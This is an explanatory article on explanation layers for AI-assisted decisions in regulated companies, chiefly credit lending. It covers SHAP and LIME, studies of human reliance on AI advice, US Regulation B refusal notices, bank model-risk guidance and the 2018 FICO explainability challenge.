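# Explanation layers for human decisions with AI in regulated companies

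## What an explanation layer does, and how its value is measured

An explanation layer is the part of a decision system that turns a model's output into reasons a person can read and use. Banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers build these layers because they often have a statistical model score a case and an employee, the reviewer, make the final decision after seeing the model's output. Engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. Most of the methods come from explainable AI, a research field that developed around models too complex for anyone to read directly. It is harder to determine whether explanations help reviewers make better decisions than whether a system can produce them.

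### One loan application, from data to record

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. The system gathers her income, debts, length of employment and payment history, and a model built on past loans converts them into a score, say a 12% chance of default. The bank has set the system to automatically approve applications that score below 5% and refuse those above 25%. Scores in between form the review band, so her case goes to a reviewer. Widening the band takes more staff time but leaves fewer doubtful cases to the model.

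The reviewer sees the score, a recommendation to refuse the loan, and an explanation that the applicant's short time in her present job and high card balance raised the risk, while six years without a missed payment lowered it. The reviewer notices that the applicant only moved from a subsidiary to its parent company, so the short tenure means little, and approves the loan. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation, like this one, is called an override. The system then records the input data, the model version, the score, the explanation shown, the decision and the reviewer's reasons.

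The review band contains the cases on which the model is least certain. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the same arrangement in a live fraud-prevention system for an online retailer, where analysts accept or decline only the payments whose risk score falls within the band. A model with an excellent record over all payments may do much worse on these, and the explanation given to a reviewer has to be useful on these cases.

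Systems organize the material differently. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk assessment, separates the prediction, the relevant passages of lending policy, the explanation and the financial analytics so that the reviewer can inspect each one before making the lending decision. Its components returned the expected outputs in controlled tests, but those results do not establish whether loan officers make better lending decisions with the system.

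### Who reads the explanation

TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for smaller firms from a publicly funded German project, lists customers, employees and supervisory authorities among the people to whom a company must be able to explain its decisions. The explanation each person needs depends on their role. The reviewer has perhaps a minute or two to judge whether to trust the score in this case. The customer wants to know why the bank refused, whether it relied on a wrong fact, and what would change the decision. A model validator, who tests the model before and during use, looks across thousands of cases for an input with too much influence or a pattern that makes no economic sense. A supervisor or auditor has to reconstruct from the record, months later, who decided what and why.

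*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application, from global explanations, which describe the patterns in the model as a whole. Reviewers and customers mostly need local explanations, while validators mostly need global ones. Readers also differ in how much time they have. Someone checking for discrimination may spend hours on the model's outputs, but someone at a patient's bedside cannot. Jesus and colleagues conclude that any test of an explanation must have its intended readers use it for their own task.

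### The main kinds of explanation

In a transparent model, such as a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, a person can read the whole calculation. That calculation is the explanation, so the explanation always matches how the model produced its score. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its score.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the score. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), lenders commonly use two such methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. LIME makes many small changes to the case, observes how the score responds, and fits a simple model that holds only in the neighbourhood of that case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, gives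 the formula:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the bank's model, *g* is a candidate simple model, and π defines the neighbourhood of the applicant *x*. *L* measures how poorly *g* matches *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The method picks the *g* with the smallest sum of *L* and Ω, so by design it trades some accuracy for readability.

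A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the card balance had been 2,000 euros lower. Many such changes usually exist, so a search procedure has to choose among them. Counterfactuals suit customers because they suggest something to do, but only if the customer can make the change.

Another approach shows similar past cases, such as four earlier applicants to whom the model gave similar scores, and how their loans turned out. The reader has to work out what the cases have in common. Evidence highlighting marks the words in a document or the regions of an image that most influenced the output, so the reader can examine them and form a view.

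A written rationale is a justification in prose, now usually produced by a language model. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. In the experiments in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, language models that were not given a ranking of the important inputs gave reasons that generally matched the credit model's poorly. The paper therefore recommends using language models to explain an attribution that an auditor can check, but advises against replacing the attribution with their explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

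### Fidelity, understanding, trust and decision quality

A claim that an explanation "works" can mean four different things. One is fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. Researchers often test fidelity by deletion, removing the inputs listed as important in the explanation and checking whether the model's score changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites earlier warnings that explanations unrelated to the model can do well on such tests.

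Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing a reader's understanding through forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that it can rise while understanding does not improve. Decision quality is the share of cases the reviewer gets right. A company would also measure the time spent and the cost of each type of error.

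*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured both trust and decision quality. In the study, 102 online participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and most saw a recommendation with an explanation, which was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or four pictures of similar meals. On a five-point scale, participants trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17), and more with the ingredient list than with the pictures (3.68 against 3.44). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and 48% with the list. A company that chose between the two formats by asking users how much they trusted the AI would therefore have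 picked the one with which people corrected fewer of its errors.

Trust has some value as a measure because it is related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice they followed was right.

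### Reliance, worked through on 100 cases

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets the goal of complementary performance, in which the person and the model together decide better than either does alone.

Suppose a model and a reviewer each judge the same 100 loan cases, where the right answer is either yes or no. The model is right on 80 and the reviewer, working alone, is right on 75. If their errors are independent, both are right on 60 cases, only the model on 20, only the reviewer on 15, and neither on 5. They disagree on 35 cases, and the number of correct final decisions depends on how the reviewer handles those.

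| How the reviewer treats disagreements | Follows the model where only the model is right (20 cases) | Follows the model where only the reviewer is right (15 cases) | Pair is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Follows it four times in five, right or wrong | 16 | 12 | 79 |
| Always follows the model | 20 | 15 | 80 |
| Follows it selectively | 16 | 6 | 85 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 20 | 0 | 95 |

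The first row shows pure underreliance and the third shows pure overreliance. If the reviewer switches to the model's answer in a share *a* of the 20 cases where only the model is right, and keeps their own answer in a share *s* of the 15 where only the reviewer is right, the pair gets 60 + 20*a* + 15*s* cases right. About ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure these two shares, under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If the reviewer instead follows the model at the same rate *p* whether it is right or wrong, the pair gets 75 + 5*p* right, which never exceeds 80. So an explanation that only makes people more willing to accept advice can at best raise the pair to the model's own score of 80, and the pair can exceed that only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

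In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice without making them much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Bansal and colleagues tested crowd workers on two sets of product reviews and on law-school admission questions, choosing examples so that the AI was about as accurate as the people. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided workers 82%. Workers who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance. Workers who also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words, reached 88%, a difference well within chance. Across the tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its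 two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Greater acceptance alone can produce such a gain whenever the model is right more often than not.

The form of the explanation can also shift the two shares in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown examples switched to correct advice more often than those shown feature attributions, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often. The net effect depends on how many cases of each type the reviewer sees.

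The 95 in the table is generous because it assumes the reviewer's and the model's errors are independent. If the reviewer got wrong every case the model gets wrong, plus five more, the ceiling would be 80 and no explanation could raise it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends calculating the best attainable score first, then measuring how far the human and AI together fall short of it. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that credited explanations with improving team accuracy and found that, with one possible exception, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the team. In one of those studies, on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the model, while the model alone scored 87.0%.

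Yes-or-no decisions are also easier, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. When there are many possible answers, as in a diagnosis, a reviewer can spot the model's error and still choose another wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which two people can both tell perfectly when an AI is correct, but their teams with the AI score 82% and 55% because they use its advice differently. The paper therefore favors overall team performance as the measure.

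### Three levels of test, and the arm without an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. At the least demanding level, researchers compute a measure, such as fidelity or the number of inputs in the explanation, without human participants. At the next level, lay people do a simplified task. The most demanding is the application-grounded test, an experiment in which professionals do their real task with real data. Computed measures are appropriate while a method is immature, or once experiments with people have shown that they track something useful, but research too often goes no further than these measures.

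Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The figure is rough because the search looked for words such as "user evaluation" in titles and abstracts, so it would miss studies that mentioned participants only in the body. Even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Tests with professionals are rarer still. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

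Participants' lack of expertise is not the only reason simplified tasks can mislead. Buçinca and colleagues ran a second version of their meal experiment in which people had to guess what the AI would decide, and 58% of them placed more trust in the AI that showed similar pictures. When people had to judge the meals themselves, 65% placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients. The results probably differed because people have to study the explanation to guess an AI's output, but someone making their own decision, such as a loan officer with forty files waiting, can skip it.

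An experiment with people, at any level, needs the right comparison. Jesus and colleagues use three arms: the case data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. The middle arm is easy to leave out, but without it researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score. The meal experiment has all three. Participants were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with a recommendation, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Adding the explanation therefore raised accuracy by 6 points, but without the middle arm it would seem to have raised it by 28. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, slightly more often than participants in the best arm. Bansal and colleagues set a stricter standard by also including the model's confidence in the comparison arm, since most models can supply it and an explanation should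 add something beyond it.

Even a well-designed experiment may differ from real work in when people see the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis have people decide first, then see the advice, then revise, so that researchers can observe changes of mind. Deciding first may itself improve the outcome. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. If a bank's screen shows the score from the start, its reviewers may rely on the model more than such experiments suggest.

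## Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a civil-rights law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements the Act. It dates from the 1970s, long before the European right to an explanation. Lenders then used loan officers and simple scorecards to decide most applications, but now they also have to explain refusals based on models that may use hundreds of inputs.

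### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explains most of the detail in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score, because these reasons are too vague, according to the passage of the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

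The lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor because it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of her car counted heavily against her, the lender must include it in the notice. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the terms of the previous section, the notice is a short feature attribution without amounts. It does not have to contain a counterfactual, so an applicant can receive a lawful notice and still not know what would have changed the decision.

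The commentary also covers the review band, which it calls the "gray band". If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the application passes the scoring stage and a reviewer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the reviewer examined, even if the model had scored the same facts. If the score falls in the band and the reviewer refuses, the reasons must come from both. When a reviewer refuses an application, the bank therefore cannot write the notice from the model's explanation alone and needs the reviewer to record their grounds.

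A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score but may not explain the refusal, so disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B.

### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

The CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, on how these duties apply to complex models. In the first, it said that lenders must give the same reasons even when they do not understand their own model well enough to do so. In the second, the CFPB (2024) said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if its model used something else. If a model turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation,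 even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit line because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

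The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, on May 12, 2025. The agency wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back enforcement. It argued that many of the documents went beyond the statute, but it did not cite either circular as an example. It also said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

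The withdrawal probably changed less than it seems to. The circulars never bound lenders by themselves, and their main points rest on commentary that remains in place, including the rules on factors actually scored and on factors whose relevance may be unclear to the applicant. Lenders lost the circulars' worked examples, which the agency no longer treats as a guide to enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explained to lawyers how they could still use the withdrawn interpretations in consumers' lawsuits (NCLC, 2025).

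A larger amendment to Regulation B in 2026 also left the notice requirements unchanged. The CFPB published the rule on April 22, with effect from July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three core changes: the rule removes liability for practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special lending programs run by for-profit companies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) attacks the rule but lists the section on notices among those it did not change. A fair-housing organization has sued to have the rule struck down.

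Under the new rule, an applicant who learns that she was refused because of an apparently neutral factor can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge that factor's unequal effect. Some state laws still allow such claims, and courts may yet read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently.

### From model output to reason codes

A lender produces its reasons for refusing a loan in two steps, which *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes separately. First, the lender finds the inputs that did the most to worsen the applicant's score. Then it translates them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of employment". Software usually does the translation, but people at the lender decide beforehand which inputs belong under which phrase, and whether to use the phrases on the sample forms or write their own. The lender also has to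 add any reason from outside the model, such as a rule against lending to anyone with a bankruptcy on file.

Even with older models, lenders group related inputs so that the phrases make sense to the applicant. Larger models require much more grouping. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a complex one might have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. As the lender combines more inputs into four phrases, the applicant learns less about what the model did.

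On a scorecard, the first step is little more than subtraction, because each factor has its own points. Under the commentary, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In a complex model, an input has no points of its own because its effect depends on the other inputs. SHAP, one of the two attribution methods introduced in the previous section, gives each input a value that can be used instead.

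### The Shapley formula with two inputs

The rule that SHAP borrows from game theory is called the Shapley value. In credit, the players are the inputs, and the payoff to be divided is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference applicant. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

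Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the risk the model predicts for an artificial applicant who has the real applicant's values for the inputs in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The bracket is the change in predicted risk when input *i* switches from the reference value to the real one. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *i* if the inputs switch one at a time in random order.

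A model might predict default risk from two inputs, debt and payment record. The reference applicant has modest debt, a clean payment record and a predicted risk of 10%. The real applicant has high debt, a missed payment and a predicted risk of 50%. Replacing only the reference applicant's debt with the real applicant's raises the predicted risk from 10% to 20%, and replacing only the payment record raises it to 25%.

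If debt switches first, it adds 10 points, and if it switches second, it takes the risk from 25% to 50% and adds 25. The missed payment adds 15 points when it goes first and 30 when it goes second. Each share is the average over the two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50-25) = 17.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed payment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(25-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50-20) = 22.5$$

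The shares add up to 40 points, the whole gap between 10% and 50%, and the missed payment becomes the first reason. On their own, the two inputs add only 10 and 15 points. The other 15 arise because high debt and a missed payment together raise this model's estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula gives half of that extra to each. This equal split is a convention that seems fair, but nothing in the applicant's file shows that half of the joint effect belongs to her debt.

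With two inputs, the model has to score four combinations. The two most complex models that Blattner and Spiess built themselves each have 652 inputs, which gives 2⁶⁵² combinations, so software has to use shortcuts or approximations.

### A different reference applicant

Suppose the lender now compares the same woman with a second reference applicant, who has the same modest debt as the first but a slightly flawed payment record. The model and her 50% risk have not changed.

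| | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's own risk | 10% | 15% |
| With the real applicant's debt only | 20% | 35% |
| With the real applicant's missed payment only | 25% | 25% |
| With both | 50% | 50% |
| Share of debt | 17.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Share of the missed payment | 22.5 points | 12.5 points |

Debt is now the first reason. Her missed payment stands out less when compared with a record that already has a blemish, so its share falls by 10 points.

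Both lists are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different reference. If the first reference represents the average of all applicants and the second represents people who only just passed, the lender can cite the commentary in support of either. The second comparison is arguably more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time, since it measures her against the standard she missed. With only two inputs, both would appear on the notice regardless of their order, but with hundreds, the ranking determines which four appear. A lender that updates its reference group can therefore change the reasons people receive without changing the model, so it should store the reference group with the model version if it wants to reconstruct an old notice.

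### Inputs that carry the same information

Many inputs in a credit file move together. With the first reference applicant, suppose the model records the missed payment twice, as 30 days late and as 60 days late, and each input carries half of the effect. The formula gives each of them 11.25 points and leaves debt at 17.5, so debt moves to the top of the list even though the model treats the applicant as before. The lender can avoid this by adding up the points of related inputs before ranking them, but then the ranking depends on how the lender groups them.

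Correlated inputs cause a second problem because the formula scores artificial applicants. Switching inputs one at a time can produce an applicant whose average card balance over the year is higher than her highest balance, which is impossible, so the model's prediction for her may mean very little. Some versions of SHAP avoid impossible combinations by filling in values typical of people who resemble the applicant. But these versions can attribute part of the prediction to an input the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use, and Regulation B allows lenders to cite only factors they actually scored.

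### Tests on 3,000 refused applicants

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, tested such tools with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase. They built models to predict serious default within two years, using credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs. The two complex models, a larger neural network and a model that combines many decision trees, used all 652 inputs.

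The researchers then sampled 3,000 people whose default risk was above 10% according to the tree model, and used that figure as the cut-off for refusal. They tested nine tools, five sold by companies and four that they set up themselves from free software. Each tool was used to identify the four inputs that drove the refusal for each person and each model.

Nobody knows the true reasons for such a model's decisions, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant as similar as possible on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it accepts many of these similar applicants, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the model would then accept the applicant. The table shows the averages, with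 four randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Complex models: lookalikes accepted | Complex models: accepted after changes | Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | Logistic regression: accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest risk-raising shares | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

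On the complex models, SHAP did far better than chance, while LIME did barely better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where it outperformed SHAP in the second test. This makes sense because LIME usually fits a simple linear model, and a logistic regression is already close to linear. A lender that checked LIME on its old logistic regression and then used it on a new, complex model could give badly wrong reasons for refusing loans without noticing.

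Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP share regardless of sign, and with those the model accepted up to 24% of the lookalikes. This is probably because such a ranking can include inputs that counted in the applicant's favor, which cannot be reasons for refusing her.

Even with the best tool, changing all four inputs got only 15% of applicants accepted. Each input has a small weight in a model with hundreds of inputs, some of these people were far above the cut-off, and the test kept values within the range found in the data. In a separate exercise, the companies had to propose changes that would get each person accepted within a year. For the complex models, a few realistic changes were often not enough. The CFPB's 2023 circular described the notice as a way for consumers to improve their credit status, but a true list of reasons may not help them much with that.

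The tests cover only the first of the lender's two steps. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not check whether the reason codes an applicant reads would match what the tools found. The researchers had also revised their models much less than a lender would. The gap between SHAP and LIME on the complex models is large enough that it would probably remain without these two limitations, but the exact percentages may differ at a real lender.

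### Do two tools give the same reasons?

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four inputs matched when two tools explained the same refusal by the same model. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 2.38 inputs for the logistic regression and 1.79, less than half of the list, for the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.14 and 0.31, respectively.

The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement among good tools disappears once related inputs count as one. Their counts only partly support this. When they sorted the inputs into 14 groups by type of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, agreement between the better SHAP tools on complex models rose from 1.79 to 2.25. It reached 3.10 with four groups based on loan product, such as mortgage or credit card. But groups that broad make almost any two lists look alike. Across all pairs of tools,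 including the poor ones, agreement rose from 0.74 to 3.51. The better evidence is their finding that when good tools listed different inputs, those inputs tended to be closely correlated.

The reasons were even less stable across models. When the same kind of tool explained the same person's result under two different models, the lists of reasons overlapped by at most 30%, and often by less than 10%. The tools may not be at fault, since the models may actually have relied on different inputs. But a lender that replaces its model can expect many people to get different reasons for the same refusal.

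Regulation B does not prescribe one method for selecting the reasons for a refusal, so two lenders can send the same person different lists of reasons and both comply. A list that is little better than random does not comply, but the applicant cannot tell it from one that does.

### What bank supervisors ask of the tools

In large banks, the people who validate models are responsible for catching a poor tool. The relevant document is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators issued on April 17, 2026, to replace guidance from 2011. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

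Validation includes examining whether a model's design makes sense. The regulators accept that for some models a theoretical review may be less practical than other checks, such as interpretability measures or comparison against other models. They do not specify which interpretability measures to use or how accurate these must be. They also expect banks to validate products bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps its code secret, and many explanation tools for credit models are products of this kind.

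The guidance has little force of its own because the regulators wrote that failure to comply with it will not result in supervisory criticism. They may still act on violations of law, such as an inaccurate refusal notice, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the regulators leave each bank to decide on controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance could therefore cover only part of an explanation layer. If a conventional model computes the score and a language model writes up the reasons, the guidance covers only the conventional model.

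The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Blattner and Spiess had cited the 1997 guidance to support a stricter expectation that developers should be able to defend every relationship in a credit model as an intuitive sign of default risk. The OCC added that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI.

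The withdrawn 2022 circular also reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of any method that only approximates their model, but it did not explain how. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, but neither the commentary nor the new guidance sets a test for the tools used to find those reasons. Lenders have to devise their own tests, and the lookalike test would be an easy place to start because it needs only the model and past applications.

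## The FICO credit challenge and the accuracy cost of a transparent model

A lender that can read its model's whole calculation can find the reasons for a refusal without a separate tool. Many lenders and researchers have assumed that such a transparent model must predict less accurately than a complex one. The FICO challenge, a public contest in 2018, let researchers test this assumption on real loan data, and two of the award-winning teams submitted transparent models.

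### The contest and its winners

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score is the most widely used in the United States, organized the challenge. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the dataset held 10,459 applications for home-equity lines of credit (revolving loans secured on the borrower's house) of $5,000 to $150,000. Each application came with 23 inputs from anonymized credit records. Teams had to predict whether the borrower would fall about 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so these were probably unusually difficult cases.

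FICO asked for models that were both accurate and explainable. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* that the guidelines asked for explanations of the model as a whole and of single predictions, but did not require a transparent model. Teams could build a black box, meaning a model too complex or too secret for people to read, and explain it afterwards. Chen and Lin's team, from Duke and two other universities, built a transparent model anyway. Each of the 23 inputs already meant something by itself, and the team expected most algorithms to perform almost equally well on such data. They were less sure that they had given FICO what it needed, since a company may prefer to keep its formula secret.

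IBM Research won with an even simpler model, which *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes as two rules with three conditions each. One rule, quoted in *TED* (2018), classifies an applicant as a good risk if she has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a summary credit score of at least 70, and card balances of no more than 63% of her limits. The two rules were right 72% of the time, while the best model of any kind reached about 74%.

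FICO's judging method favored short rules. Data scientists who knew the field saw each team's explanations without the model's predictions and had to guess what those predictions were. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed the other 30%. This test is the forward simulation described in the first section, so IBM's win shows that people could quickly work out what its model would do, but not that a loan officer would make better decisions with it.

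A team of undergraduates came second, according to NYU's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. The Duke team received a separate FICO Recognition Award. FICO did not disclose the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the result was.

### Accuracy and ranking on the contest data

IBM's rules put every applicant into one of two groups. A bank that wants a review band needs to rank applicants from safest to riskiest. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repays. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

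In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared their Duke model with other methods on the contest data. They divided the data into ten parts, tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine, and averaged the ten results. They ran most methods twice, once on the original inputs and once after dividing each input into ranges, as the Duke model does.

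| Model | Can a person read it? | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's contest model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Duke's simpler version, a single sum of points | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression, inputs in ranges | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), inputs in ranges | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network, inputs in ranges | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |
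| Logistic regression, original inputs | Yes | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| IBM's rule-learning method | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The first five models are practically tied. How the team prepared the inputs made more difference than the choice of model. Part of that difference may come from the handling of missing values, which FICO coded as −7, −8 and −9. A logistic regression on the original inputs treats −9 as a very low number, whereas the Duke team gave each code its own term.

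The team ran these tests itself, and the rival models may have been capable of better results. Random forests, another method that combines many trees, did worse than logistic regression on the same inputs, which is unusual and may mean they were only lightly tuned. The AUC for the rule-learning method also looks too low. On data split almost evenly between defaulters and repayers, a yes-or-no model that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71. Even with that AUC, it would rank applicants much less well than the sums of points. IBM's simpler model therefore lost about two percentage points of accuracy and considerably more in ranking.

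### How a monotonic constraint works

The Duke model gives an applicant points for each input, much like a scorecard. These are the points for the summary credit score, on which a higher value is better:

| Summary credit score | Steps added to the starting value of −1.094 | Total risk points |
|---|---|---|
| 81 or higher | None | −1.094 |
| 76 to 80 | 0.768 | −0.326 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.768 + 0.595 | +0.269 |
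| 64 to 70 | 0.768 + 0.595 + 0.748 | +1.017 |
| Below 64 | 0.768 + 0.595 + 0.748 + 0.782 | +1.799 |

The fitting procedure sets one step for each threshold, such as 0.768 points for a score below 81, instead of setting the five totals separately. Everyone with a score on file starts at −1.094 and gets the step for each threshold their score is below. An applicant with a score of 73 is below 81 and 76, so she gets two steps and ends at 0.269. An applicant with a score of 33 is below all four thresholds and gets every step. No step may be negative, so the risk points can never rise as the credit score improves.

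This is a monotonic constraint, and FICO required one for several inputs. Without it, a few people with long credit histories who happened to default could lead the model to treat a longer history as a higher risk. The lender might then have to give an applicant a reason that makes no sense. Chen and colleagues warn that such a pattern could violate fair-lending rules. On the contest data, the constrained models did at least as well as the unconstrained ones.

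The guarantee covers one input at a time, with the others held fixed. A borrower who pays off a card and closes the account changes several inputs at once, so her score may still get worse. A monotonic constraint also does not make a model readable. A person cannot follow hundreds of boosted trees by hand, even though *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists boosted trees with monotonic constraints among its interpretable models.

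### A transparent model still needs an explanation layer

The Duke model sorts its 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. The model calculates a probability of default for each group, and a weighted sum of the ten gives the final risk. Anyone can follow this calculation, but few reviewers would have time to work through it for every applicant, so the team added shorter explanations.

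One explanation lists the four factors that contributed most to an applicant's predicted risk. For a sample applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, the third factor is that her accounts have been on file for an average of 48 months or less, and the fourth is that the average is 69 months or less. Both come from the same input, and anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth. A lender that copied the list into a refusal notice would use two of its four reasons on one fact. So even with a transparent model, the lender has to decide how to group and word the reasons.

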